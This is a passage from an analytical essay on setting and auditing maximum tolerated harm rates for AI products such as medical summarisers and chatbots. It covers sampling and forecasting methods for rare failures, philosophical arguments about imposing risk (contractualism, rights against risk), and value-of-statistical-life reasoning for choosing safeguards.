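- When it advertises a metric about its AI's output, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not mislead customers about the accuracy of its products or how it tests them.
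- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses, limitations and risks to patients.

*Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) adds that the state will periodically check the company's compliance. The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was accurate.

To support the claim, Pieces would have needed to define a severe hallucination in writing before counting began, then find none in a random sample of at least 300,000 summaries from one version of the product. It had produced enough summaries, but checking them takes a long time. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours,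 or about 230 people working full time for a year. Checking only for severe errors might be faster. The older claim of under 0.1% would need only 3,000 summaries with no severe errors, which a few clinicians could review in a year.

Even a sample of 300,000 might not be enough. The 2023 release contained a million summaries, about 14 per patient. If an error in one summary carries over into the next, a patient's summaries are far from independent, and the sample contains less information than the same number of independent summaries would.

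Software could do most of the reading. Suppose an automated checker catches 80% of severe errors. If it reads 375,000 summaries and clinicians find no severe errors among those it flags, the claim holds. Someone has to measure the 80% first, for example by planting known errors among real summaries and counting how many the checker catches. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the estimate should err on the low side.

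All this would have measured errors in documents. A doctor who notices that a summary lists the wrong drug can prevent any harm, so the rate of harm to patients could be far lower than the rate of severe errors. A lower rate would take even more cases to measure.

### Random samples of real use

Meta and YouTube measure a similar rate, which is how often people see content that breaks their rules. They draw random samples of views, have human reviewers label them, and publish the estimated share that were of rule-breaking content, which the industry calls prevalence. Sampling is better than counting user complaints because it can also find violations that nobody reported.

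Random sampling works for problems that are visible on the page and not too rare. If 5 in 10,000 views break a rule, a sample of 100,000 views will contain about 50 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. The hypothetical chatbot causes one serious harm per 200 million conversations. To show that the rate was no higher than that, reviewers would have to sample 600 million conversations without finding a harm, and they would still have to know what happened to each user afterwards.

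A chatbot developer could instead report how common warning signs are, such as how often the chatbot responds badly when a user mentions suicide. It could sample heavily from conversations that an automated filter flags and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to represent all use. The sample of unflagged conversations is essential because it is the only check on what the filter misses. Unlike OpenAI's figures on distress among ChatGPT users, this would measure the chatbot's behaviour, though still not any harm that follows.

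### Forecasting rare outputs

Researchers have found ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without waiting for it to appear. A query has some probability of producing a bad answer even if the first answer is fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each query in a small test set, fit a trend to the ten most dangerous queries, and extend it to the more dangerous ones expected in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

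Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The real rate is then about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 this way from just 500 samples.

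Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common enough to count. They then use those failures to estimate the failure rate in the trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. They could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

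These methods make it much cheaper to test a new model before release, and they could warn a developer early that it may exceed its ceiling. But they are too imprecise to show whether a developer has met its ceiling when the forecast is close to it. If a developer forecasts 100 harms a week and could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real queries would resemble the test queries, and acknowledged that attackers may adapt. Above all, like xAI's abandoned limits, the methods measure a model's behaviour rather than harm to people.

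### Outside audit

A developer that measures its own harm rate chooses the definition, the sample and the reviewers, and it benefits from a low result. An outside auditor can take over those choices. It can draw the sample from the full logs and plant errors to test the reviewers. It can also check which cases the developer excluded and whether the definition changed between periods, but it cannot find harms that left no record.

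Under the Pieces settlement, the company does not have to explain its metric in its advertising if an independent auditor's findings support its claim. A hospital could then learn that an auditor had confirmed the rate of "severe" errors without learning which errors counted as severe. A developer that makes a public commitment on harm should have to provide both the audit and the definition.

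## When it is permissible to impose a small risk on many people

An auditor can check whether a developer stayed under its ceiling, but not whether the developer was entitled to expose people to the risk in the first place. The moral case for a stated tolerance has four premises:

1. It can be permissible to deploy a product that will seriously harm someone.
2. If so, there is some rate of harm above which deploying that product is wrong.
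3. The deployer ought to form a view of what that rate is.
4. The deployer ought to make that view public.

Anyone who thinks companies may sell cars already accepts the first premise, that it is sometimes permissible to impose a small risk on many people. Philosophers disagree about why it is permissible, and this matters because their explanations differ on how much harm is allowed and who is protected.

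### Adding up harms and benefits

The simplest explanation is that the benefits can outweigh the harms. A deployer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for everyone, and chooses the option with the highest total. To compare deaths with small conveniences, it usually has to put a money value on small risks of death.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the usual argument for this method. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Random variation averages out over so many accidents, so compulsory belts will save about 100 lives a year. It would also average out for a chatbot with a billion users, but not for a risk of human extinction, which could happen only once.

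Hansson objects that adding up expected deaths ignores who bears the harm. Suppose a chemical factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so the method favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. About nine extra expected deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one person. But if the gas were less toxic and the expected deaths were equal, few people would think the choice made no difference.

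### The complaint of the person who dies

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, leads to a harder objection to the first premise. Contractualists hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person, under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time and do not add them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. Suppose a chatbot user dies after following bad advice, while each of the other users gains some convenience. If nobody may add up the conveniences, the dead user's complaint is stronger than anyone else's, and the developer should never have released the product.

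Whether this objection works depends on when contractualists assess the complaints. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) uses an example that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out and criticises. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give all of them one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
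|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying; the rest are unharmed | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die; the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

Contractualists who judge after the event (*ex post*) look at the worst complaint anyone will actually have. Some child will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2, so they choose Vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg. Contractualists who judge before the event (*ex ante*) discount each complaint by its probability, so they choose Vaccine 2. Scanlon judged after the event but, as Rüger notes, later changed his position and credited Frick.

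Frick's main argument starts with a single child. Suppose Ann's life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her, while Vaccine 1 is worth only 8, so anyone who cared about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. If a child dies, the doctors can honestly tell the parents that they did what was best for that child, given what they knew.

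A chatbot developer could defend its product in the same way. In the invented example from earlier, each user has about a 1 in 192,000 chance of serious harm a year. If a year's use is worth that risk to every user, nobody has a strong complaint beforehand, even though some will certainly be harmed. This is a good reply to the objection, but it works only if the benefits outweigh the risk for each person exposed, not just on average.

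Rüger thinks that contractualists who judge beforehand end up allowing the aggregation they reject. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where thicker glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the box with thinner glass, contractualists tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in that box. Rüger values death at 0, disfigurement at 9.5 and full health at 10, which gives every hostage better prospects if the villain shoots at the one box (9.62 against 9.52). A contractualist who judges beforehand must then let someone die to spare 25 others a minor injury, only because nobody can see who will die.

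On this view, a developer might be better off not knowing which users are in danger. Frick partly addresses this problem. If identifying the children for whom a vaccine would fail required a very expensive test, Frick would let doctors give the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend on information. This suggests that they would have to run the test if it were cheap. Chatbot developers often have a cheap way to identify users in danger, since people in crisis tell the chatbot about it. A developer that could recognise these users and doesn't try can hardly defend itself by citing the risk to an average user.

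Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy before or after its outcome is known. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), judging afterwards makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging beforehand makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live with.

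### Rights against risk

Another objection to the first premise is that people have a right not to be put at risk. If that right were absolute, it would be wrong to drive or to heat a house with coal, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but denies that it is absolute. If you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards. I could not take it just for pleasure, or if you needed it to survive. McCarthy concludes that infringing a right is permissible only if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right, and measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The pleasure of a country drive can justify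 a tiny risk to people near the road. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and normally no benefit could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

Hansson starts from a similar right and looks for a rule for when others may override it. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, any pedestrian could veto all car traffic. Drivers can reply that they exchange risks, since each accepts some danger from other cars in return for being able to drive. Hansson extends this exchange to different kinds of risk. For example, you may live near a factory whose product you never use, while people elsewhere live near the factories that supply you. But such a system could give one class nearly all the dangerous work and leave its members barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore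 allows exposing a person to risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The rule is vague about how large the system is and what a fair share would be, and Hansson calls it preliminary. An AI company could claim that everyone benefits from technological progress and that its own product is part of the exchange. To make that claim convincing, the company would have to say what the people at risk get in return.

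### Foreseeing deaths and intending them

A company that publishes a number of deaths it will tolerate can sound as if it has decided to kill people. McCarthy compares taking a Sunday drive past a neighbour's house with playing Russian roulette on the neighbour with a million-chamber gun. Both put the neighbour at a one-in-a-million risk of death. Even if the driver and the player get the same pleasure, many people would allow the drive and condemn the game. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to the difference between foreseeing a bad outcome and intending it.

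By this standard, a chatbot developer foresees deaths but does not intend them. Its plans would still succeed completely if nobody died. Publishing a ceiling of 100 serious harms a week doesn't change this, because the harms still don't help the developer reach its goals. A developer that refuses to estimate its harms also foresees them, only less precisely.

In a borderline case, a company finds that its chatbot keeps lonely users talking for longer by discouraging them from seeing friends, and it leaves the behaviour in place to raise revenue. The users' isolation is part of how the product makes money, so a low rate of harm would be a poor defence, just as using a gun with a million chambers wouldn't excuse playing Russian roulette on someone else.

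Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, finds it difficult to justify giving moral weight to intentions, and considers a principle based on the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. Selling a chatbot seems to satisfy this principle, since a seller can consistently want every user to live.

### Is there a maximum rate?

The second premise, that some rate of harm is too high, seems almost trivial. No amount of help with homework could justify releasing a chatbot that killed half its users. But it is hard to say which rates are low enough to be permissible. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's point that a theory on which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights has no obvious place for a threshold below which a risk stops counting. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that, without an adequate account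 of such a threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk.

McCarthy's sliding scale has no general cut-off. Every risk counts, and larger risks need larger benefits to justify them. For a product with known benefits, the scale implies a maximum rate of harm, although McCarthy admits that the exact maximum is left to intuition. The premise requires only that such a maximum exists. Similarly, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour can be reasonable even though there is no special moral difference between driving at 30 and driving at 31.

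McCarthy also gives a reason why limiting the risk to each person is not enough. In one example, Smith wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people each have a 1 in a million chance. A rule that ignored risks as small as 1 in a million would forbid using the pond but allow using the river, although the river leads to one expected death, 100,000 times as many as the pond. A product with a billion users is much more like the river, so it needs a limit on total expected deaths as well as on the risk to each user.

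Hansson reports that the most common proposals for lifetime risks of death too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. These are a rough guide to what people accept, which Hansson warns may differ from what they ought to accept. Using the invented chatbot for fifty years would carry a risk of serious harm of about 1 in 3,800, but that figure includes injuries as well as deaths, and a risk large enough to worry about can still be worth taking.

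### Precautions instead of a rate

The best objection to the second premise is that permissibility depends on the precautions a company takes, not on the rate of harm that remains. Courts often think about negligence this way. *Reasonable Precaution* describes a view on which reasonable care means taking all and only the precautions that cost less than the accident costs they are expected to prevent. Suppose two chatbots each cause 50 serious harms a week. One developer has adopted every worthwhile safeguard, while the other has left out a cheap filter that would prevent 20 of the harms. The second developer is acting wrongly and the first may not be, although their rates are identical.

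This shows that meeting a ceiling on the rate of harm is not enough. A ceiling still applies, though, because a product can be too dangerous to sell even after the company has taken every other reasonable precaution. Keeping the product off the market is also a precaution, but it deprives users of the product's benefits. Suppose a chatbot's benefits each week are worth as much as preventing 3,000 serious harms. If it causes more than 3,000 a week with every other safeguard in place, withdrawing it is worthwhile. The precautions test therefore implies a maximum rate of harm. The maximum could be much lower for someone who also cares about fairness.

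The stricter kind of commitment combines the two standards by requiring a developer to keep reducing harm even when it is below the ceiling. A developer that could easily go from 50 harms to 30 must do so under the duty to take precautions, while one that still causes 4,000 after using every available safeguard has exceeded the ceiling.

### One known victim or one unknown victim

A ceiling on total deaths also treats Vaccines 2 and 3 as equal, since each leads to about 1,000 deaths. Frick considers Vaccine 3 worse because doctors would be giving it to children they know it will fail, but Rüger argues persuasively that knowing a victim's name in advance does not make the death worse. Rüger imagines that the doctors tested every child and then lost the names. They would know that exactly 1,000 children were going to die, but each child's prospects would be the same as with Vaccine 2, so Frick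 would have to allow Vaccine 3. If the doctors then recovered the names, it would be odd to switch to an equally good vaccine that would fail a different 1,000 children just because nobody yet knew who they were. Switching would only favour one group over another.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) defends a preference for known people on other grounds. In its example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a 1 in 6 chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska would destroy the box because contractualists owe justification to actual people, and if the box is empty, firing the revolver would endanger someone without protecting anyone.

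This argument does little to help the developer of a popular product. At 100 expected harms a week, the developer can be practically certain that people will be harmed, even though it can't name them.

An AI developer may never be able to identify the people its product harms. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to an extra 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises the leukaemia rate from 1% to 1.5%, and nobody can tell which five of the roughly 15 patients would have been healthy without it. The third raises the lung cancer rate from 10% to 10.5%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The suffering is about the same in each case. Suicides linked to a chatbot are more like the leukaemia cases. A developer that gave less weight to unidentifiable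 victims would discount most of the people it harms and have a reason not to investigate.

Favoring known victims can also lead to more deaths. In another of Frick's examples, the money needed to rescue a trapped miner could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, who has the strongest individual claim. With 1,000 future miners, the same money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that contractualism must then be supplemented with other principles. A developer makes a similar choice if it takes engineers off a general safeguard to deal with one widely reported case.

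### Users or bystanders

Suppose one chatbot causes 100 serious harms a week to its own users, and another causes 100 a week to people whom its users attack or defraud. The totals are the same, but the users benefit from the product and can stop using it, while the bystanders may get nothing and cannot opt out. In Hansson's example of a polluting factory, the whole country shares the economic benefits while the neighbours bear all the health risks. Weighing total benefits against total harms can justify the factory without any compensation for the neighbours.

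If a product is bad for bystanders on balance, its developer can't use Frick's argument that the risk is in everyone's interest. The developer could use Hansson's rule and point to other benefits that bystanders receive, but these need to be substantial. If users and bystanders shared one ceiling, a developer could meet it by making the product safer for users and more dangerous to everyone else, which separate ceilings would prevent.

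Consent is a limited defence of imposing risks on users. McCarthy holds that a person's consent can make it permissible to expose them to a risk when doing so would otherwise be wrong. But clicking "I agree" is not meaningful consent to a risk the user has never heard of, and a child or someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to consent at all.

### A risk spread evenly or concentrated on a few

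Suppose again that all the invented chatbot's harms fall on a vulnerable 1% of its users instead of being spread evenly. A deployer who only adds up harms sees no difference between the two cases. For a contractualist who judges the risk beforehand, the strongest complaint is now 100 times as strong, and McCarthy would require a much larger benefit to justify the risk. Hansson would add that the vulnerable users must get a fair share of the benefits, which they don't if they bear all the risk but get only the same help with their emails as everyone else.

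The users most at risk might also benefit more from the product than others do. A suicidal person with nobody to call may be both the user a chatbot is most likely to harm and the one it could help most. If the help outweighs the danger for people like this, the risk could be permissible even though it is concentrated on them. To find out, the developer would have to measure both the help and the danger for this group separately from other users.

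Protecting those most at risk can conflict with preventing the most harm. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that judging risks before anyone knows who will be harmed fits people's intuitions in many such conflicts, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. Suppose a developer can implement only one of two safeguards. One prevents 10 harms a week among users with a history of psychosis, and the other prevents 15 a week spread across everyone else. A ceiling on total harms always gives the developer a reason to choose the second. Only a separate ceiling for its most vulnerable users would give it a reason to choose the first.

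### Forming a view of the rate

The third premise requires a developer to judge how much harm would be too much, which is separate from estimating how much harm its product causes now. A developer can decide that 1,000 deaths a week would be unacceptable before it knows whether the true figure is 10 or 500. This is a reply to the objection that the developer knows too little to have a view. Hansson argues that almost all real decisions involve probabilities that nobody knows exactly, and that the possibility of expert error can be a large part of the risk. A precise number could hide this, but the developer's view can be rough. Without a view, it cannot recognise when a measurement is bad enough that it should stop.

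Drawing on McCarthy's account of compensation, an AI company might object that it can promise to pay for the harm it causes without stating a rate. On this account, if whoever imposes a risk guarantees to compensate anyone who is harmed, everyone exposed is fully compensated for bearing the risk, whatever its probability. McCarthy calls it "a truly delightful feature" of this rule that nobody has to know the odds. The rule is also practical, because for a 1 in 10,000 risk, paying everyone in advance would take 10,000 times as many payments as paying only those harmed.

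That might work for broken phones, but money can't compensate a person who has died. The rule also depends on knowing who harmed whom, which McCarthy considers easier than knowing the risk. For chatbots it may be harder, because even with complete records we might learn only that 100 people in a group of thousands would otherwise have lived, and not which 100. McCarthy uses the rule to explain what a company owes after imposing a risk, so whether the company may impose it still depends on how large the risk is.

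*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the before-the-event version of contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive any compensation. On this view, if the bargain was fair when everyone accepted it, the people who are harmed have no further complaint.

### Making the view public

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. An action can be justifiable to someone without anybody explaining it to them. Drivers don't publish the risk they impose on pedestrians, and few people think they should. A company could work out a defensible limit on its rate of serious harm, keep it private and stay under it, and its users would be as safe as if it had published the number. Publication might even provoke enough outrage to make the company less candid.

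McCarthy argues that even when a benefit is large enough to justify a risk, the person imposing it ought to seek consent unless doing so would be unduly onerous. It often is, because many risks fall on a great many people or on people nobody can identify. A developer is therefore excused from asking a billion people for permission, but not from telling them about the risk, since publishing a number takes about as much effort for a billion readers as for ten. Drivers are different because everyone already knows that cars are dangerous, and most people exposed to the danger also benefit from cars. An AI developer, by contrast, may be the only one with data on the risk it imposes.

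This argument supports publishing the risk people actually face more strongly than publishing the risk the developer would tolerate. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use a chatbot mainly needs to know how often it harms teenagers. If the measured rate is 10 harms a week and the ceiling is 100, the parent learns from the ceiling only how much worse things could get before the developer has promised to act. This is useful because the product may change next month, but it matters less than the measured rate.

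Hansson's rule supports publishing the ceiling more directly. Under the rule, people may be put at risk only as part of a fair exchange, and they need to know the terms of that exchange to object to them. One of those terms is how much harm the developer will allow before it stops. But a duty to tell people the terms could be met in other ways, for instance by a regulator that sets the ceiling on their behalf after public consultation. The case for having the developer itself publish a number depends less on what it owes each user than on whether publishing the number makes it behave better.

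## The value of a statistical life

A developer that publishes a ceiling still has to choose a number, and moral theories of risk leave it to intuition. Economists have a more definite method. They look at how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, or pay to avoid them, and scale the amount up to one expected death. The result is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which US agencies have used since the 1980s to decide how much safety is worth paying for.

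### From wages to a price

Most estimates come from wages. Suppose workers in a slightly dangerous job earn $910 a year more than similar workers in a safe one, and the job adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying that year. A group of 10,000 such workers can expect one extra death a year, and together they receive $9.1 million for bearing the risk:

VSL = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $910 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9.1 million

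*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) uses this example, and $9.1 million was also the US Department of Transportation's figure at the time. Real jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists compare large numbers of workers and adjust for the other differences. *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi, 2000) reports that house and car purchases give similar values.

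The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. At that rate, eliminating a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes how people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and it doesn't apply to large ones. A VSL of $14.2 million doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount. People facing certain death can't pay more than they own to escape it, and perhaps no payment would persuade them to accept it.

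### When to stop buying safeguards

Viscusi thinks a company should make its product as safe as consumers would choose if they fully understood the risks. Carmakers could reduce road deaths by building every car like a tank, but cars would cost more and burn more fuel. At some point the extra safety is no longer worth the price. To find that point, a company can compare each safeguard's cost per expected death prevented with the VSL, and buy only those that cost less.

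Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users causes 200 deaths a year, and its developer can add three safeguards. Each row of the table assumes the safeguards above it are in place.

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that detects users in crisis | $100 million | 100 | $1 million | 100 |
| Trained staff who take over flagged conversations | $400 million | 50 | $8 million | 50 |
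| A second model that checks every answer | $900 million | 30 | $30 million | 20 |

With a VSL of $14.2 million, the developer should buy the filter and hire the staff, but add no further safeguards. The chatbot will still cause 50 deaths a year, or one for every 2 million users. This tolerated harm rate is what remains once every safeguard worth its cost is in place, rather than a number the developer picked in advance.

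The tolerated rate therefore falls as safeguards get cheaper. If the cost of the second model falls to $390 million a year, it prevents deaths at $13 million each and the developer should add it. The tolerated number of deaths then drops from 50 to 20, even though the value placed on a life is unchanged. This fits HSE's idea of a tolerable risk better than its idea of an acceptable one. A developer could publish the amount it will pay to prevent a death alongside its ceiling, and outsiders could then ask why it had not bought a particular safeguard.

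The developer has to assess each safeguard separately. All three together cost $1.4 billion and prevent 180 deaths, or about $7.8 million per death prevented, so the package looks worthwhile even though the last safeguard costs $30 million per death prevented. Bundling can also harm users. A developer that didn't want to pay for crisis staff could present them and the second model as a single proposal, at about $16 million per death prevented, and reject both. The chatbot would then cause 100 deaths a year instead of 50.

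Estimates of deaths prevented will usually be less certain than estimates of cost. If the staff prevented 25 deaths instead of 50, they would cost $16 million per death prevented and fail the test. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also assigns comparable values to preventing injuries, so a safeguard that costs more than the VSL per death prevented can still be worthwhile if it prevents many injuries too.

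### Whether to sell the product at all

A developer could follow the stopping rule perfectly and still sell a product that does more harm than good, so it has to check the total separately. At $14.2 million each, the 50 remaining deaths count as a loss of $710 million a year. The filter and the staff cost another $500 million. Suppose the chatbot is worth $3 billion a year to its users, after its other running costs. The total is then comfortably positive:

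$3,000 million − $500 million − $710 million = $1,790 million

If the chatbot is worth only $1 billion a year, the same calculation gives a loss of $210 million. The developer should then withdraw it or restrict it to more beneficial and less dangerous uses, even though the developer has bought every safeguard that passed the test.

"Worth" here means value to users, which is hard to measure for a free product and can differ greatly from the developer's revenue.

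### Why court awards are the wrong price

A company's lawyers might instead price a death at what the company would have to pay if the victim's family sued. This is usually much lower than the VSL, because courts award compensation mainly to replace what the family has lost, and a large part of that is the dead person's earnings. Viscusi puts the VSL at about ten times lost earnings.

Compensation works like life insurance, and few people want to insure their lives for the full VSL. Viscusi imagines a product with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing its buyer, at a time when the VSL was about $5 million. Insurance that paid the buyer's survivors $5 million would add $500 to the price. Most people buy far less life insurance than that, because money is of no use to them once they are dead. But a buyer might well pay $500 to remove the risk. A modest award can therefore be sensible as insurance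 but far too low as a guide to prevention.

If the invented developer used a tenth of the VSL, or $1.42 million, it would buy the filter but not hire the staff, and 50 more people would die each year. Its expected payments could be even lower, because many families would never learn, or could not prove, that a chatbot had contributed to the death.

US regulators made the same mistake in the early 1980s, when the workplace safety agency proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards and valued the deaths it would prevent by their medical costs and lost earnings. The White House budget office found that the rule failed a cost-benefit test. Viscusi's 1982 report for the government used the VSL instead, which made the estimated benefits ten times larger, and the government issued the rule the day after the report reached the White House. Carmakers also used court awards to value lives in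 the 1970s and 1980s, and jurors found the figures offensively low.

Regulatory fines can be an equally poor guide. In 2014 General Motors paid the maximum fine of $35 million for failing to report an ignition-switch defect that had caused 13 documented deaths. That is about $2.7 million per death, less than a third of the VSL at the time. Viscusi argues that penalties for defects should start at the VSL and may need to be higher, since people may object more to a death from a defect than to one that an optional safety feature would have prevented.

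### Whose choices set the price

A worker on $30,000 a year can have a VSL of millions of dollars without ever having to pay that much to stay alive. Viscusi points out that such a worker might reasonably take a $2,000 pay cut to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $20 million. The worker's inability to pay that sum therefore doesn't show that the VSL is inflated, as some people think.

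A better objection is that the VSL depends on income. Poorer people have less to spend on safety, so they tend to accept less money for taking a risk. A developer that used a separate VSL for each country might provide crisis staff for users in rich countries and not in poor ones. It can avoid this by using one figure for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does for the United States. When the people at risk pay for the safeguards themselves, a single figure may make poorer buyers pay for more safety than they want. This is a problem for cars, but a small one for a free chatbot. Adjusting further for income is more contentious. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi urged the US government to abandon a plan to weight the benefits of regulations according to who receives them.

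In their book *Priceless*, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that wages are poor evidence of consent to risk, because workers often know little about the dangers of their jobs and may have no better job to go to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out their case and replies to it in *Your Money or Your Life*, published in The New Republic. Some economists have found that the VSL of unionised workers is more than double that of other workers, and white workers receive far more for taking risks than African American workers do. These gaps are unlikely to reflect only how much each group values its safety, and they suggest that wages also measure bargaining power.

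This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure and to suspect that it is too low. The uncertainty matters less for safeguards with very high or very low costs. If the true VSL were twice the official one ($28.4 million), the invented developer would still hire the staff at $8 million per death prevented and reject the second model at $30 million. The uncertainty matters more when a safeguard's cost falls between the plausible VSLs, and in that case the developer can use the higher VSL.

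Wage studies also measure only what people accept for risks to themselves. Parents might pay much more to protect a child than to protect themselves from the same risk, which matters for a chatbot with teenage users. The workers in these studies also receive the $910, while bystanders get nothing, no matter how much the developer has spent on safeguards. Ackerman and Heinzerling ask whether a company that endangers people is "pardoned for its sins" once it has spent the official amount per life on reducing the risk.

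Sunstein accepts much of this, including that it matters who bears a risk. He also agrees that a wage premium of $60 for a 1 in 100,000 risk doesn't show that $60 is the most a polluter should have to spend to remove a similar risk. A developer could respond by using a higher value for deaths among children and bystanders, but contractualists would still object, however high that value was.

### Refusing to set a price

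Ackerman and Heinzerling would rather not put a price on life. They think doing so hides who benefits and who pays, and they want regulators to take precautions against serious threats before the science is settled. Sunstein replies that regulators would still have to decide how many precautions to take. In his example, a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water costs $900 million a year and prevents at most five deaths. Anyone who rejects the limit because of its cost has implicitly decided that preventing a death is not worth $180 million. A chatbot developer that refuses to hire crisis staff because of the expense has likewise valued a user's life at less than $8 million.

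The US Environmental Protection Agency recently stopped pricing some of the deaths that its rules prevent, though for very different reasons from Ackerman and Heinzerling's. In its January 2026 economic analysis of new emission limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing ozone and fine particles, and would report only the change in emissions until it was confident enough in its modelling. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". The announcement covers two pollutants and does not abolish the VSL, but EPA acknowledges that these pollutants accounted for most or all of the monetised benefits of many air rules.

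In a statement carried by Planet Detroit, EPA said that not monetising an effect on health is different from not valuing it. Yet its analysis includes the rule's net savings for turbine operators, roughly $34 million to $87 million over eight years, and leaves the health effects out of the total. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (Cecot, Coglianese and Dudley, 2026) describes the agency as having decided, in effect, to give those health effects no monetary value.

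Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades, and that its cost estimates are uncertain too. Hubbell has a stake in the argument because he led the team that built EPA's software for estimating these benefits. But the point about costs is easy to confirm, since EPA discusses the uncertainty in its cost estimates only briefly and still reports them in dollars.

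Later in 2026 EPA completed its repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimates that the repeals and a proposed weakening of other vehicle standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than double EPA's estimate of the savings.

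The episode supports Sunstein's point that removing the price does not by itself protect anyone. Ackerman and Heinzerling could fairly object, however, that EPA dropped the price without adopting the precautions they wanted in its place.

AI developers could easily make EPA's argument too, since their estimates of deaths will be much less certain than estimates for air pollution. But even a rough estimate can be enough for a decision. If the hypothetical developer knew only that its filter would prevent between 20 and 100 deaths a year, the filter would cost between $1 million and $5 million per death prevented, and it would be worth buying anywhere in that range.

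### How much risk of extinction to accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses the same method to ask how high a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that AI might bring.

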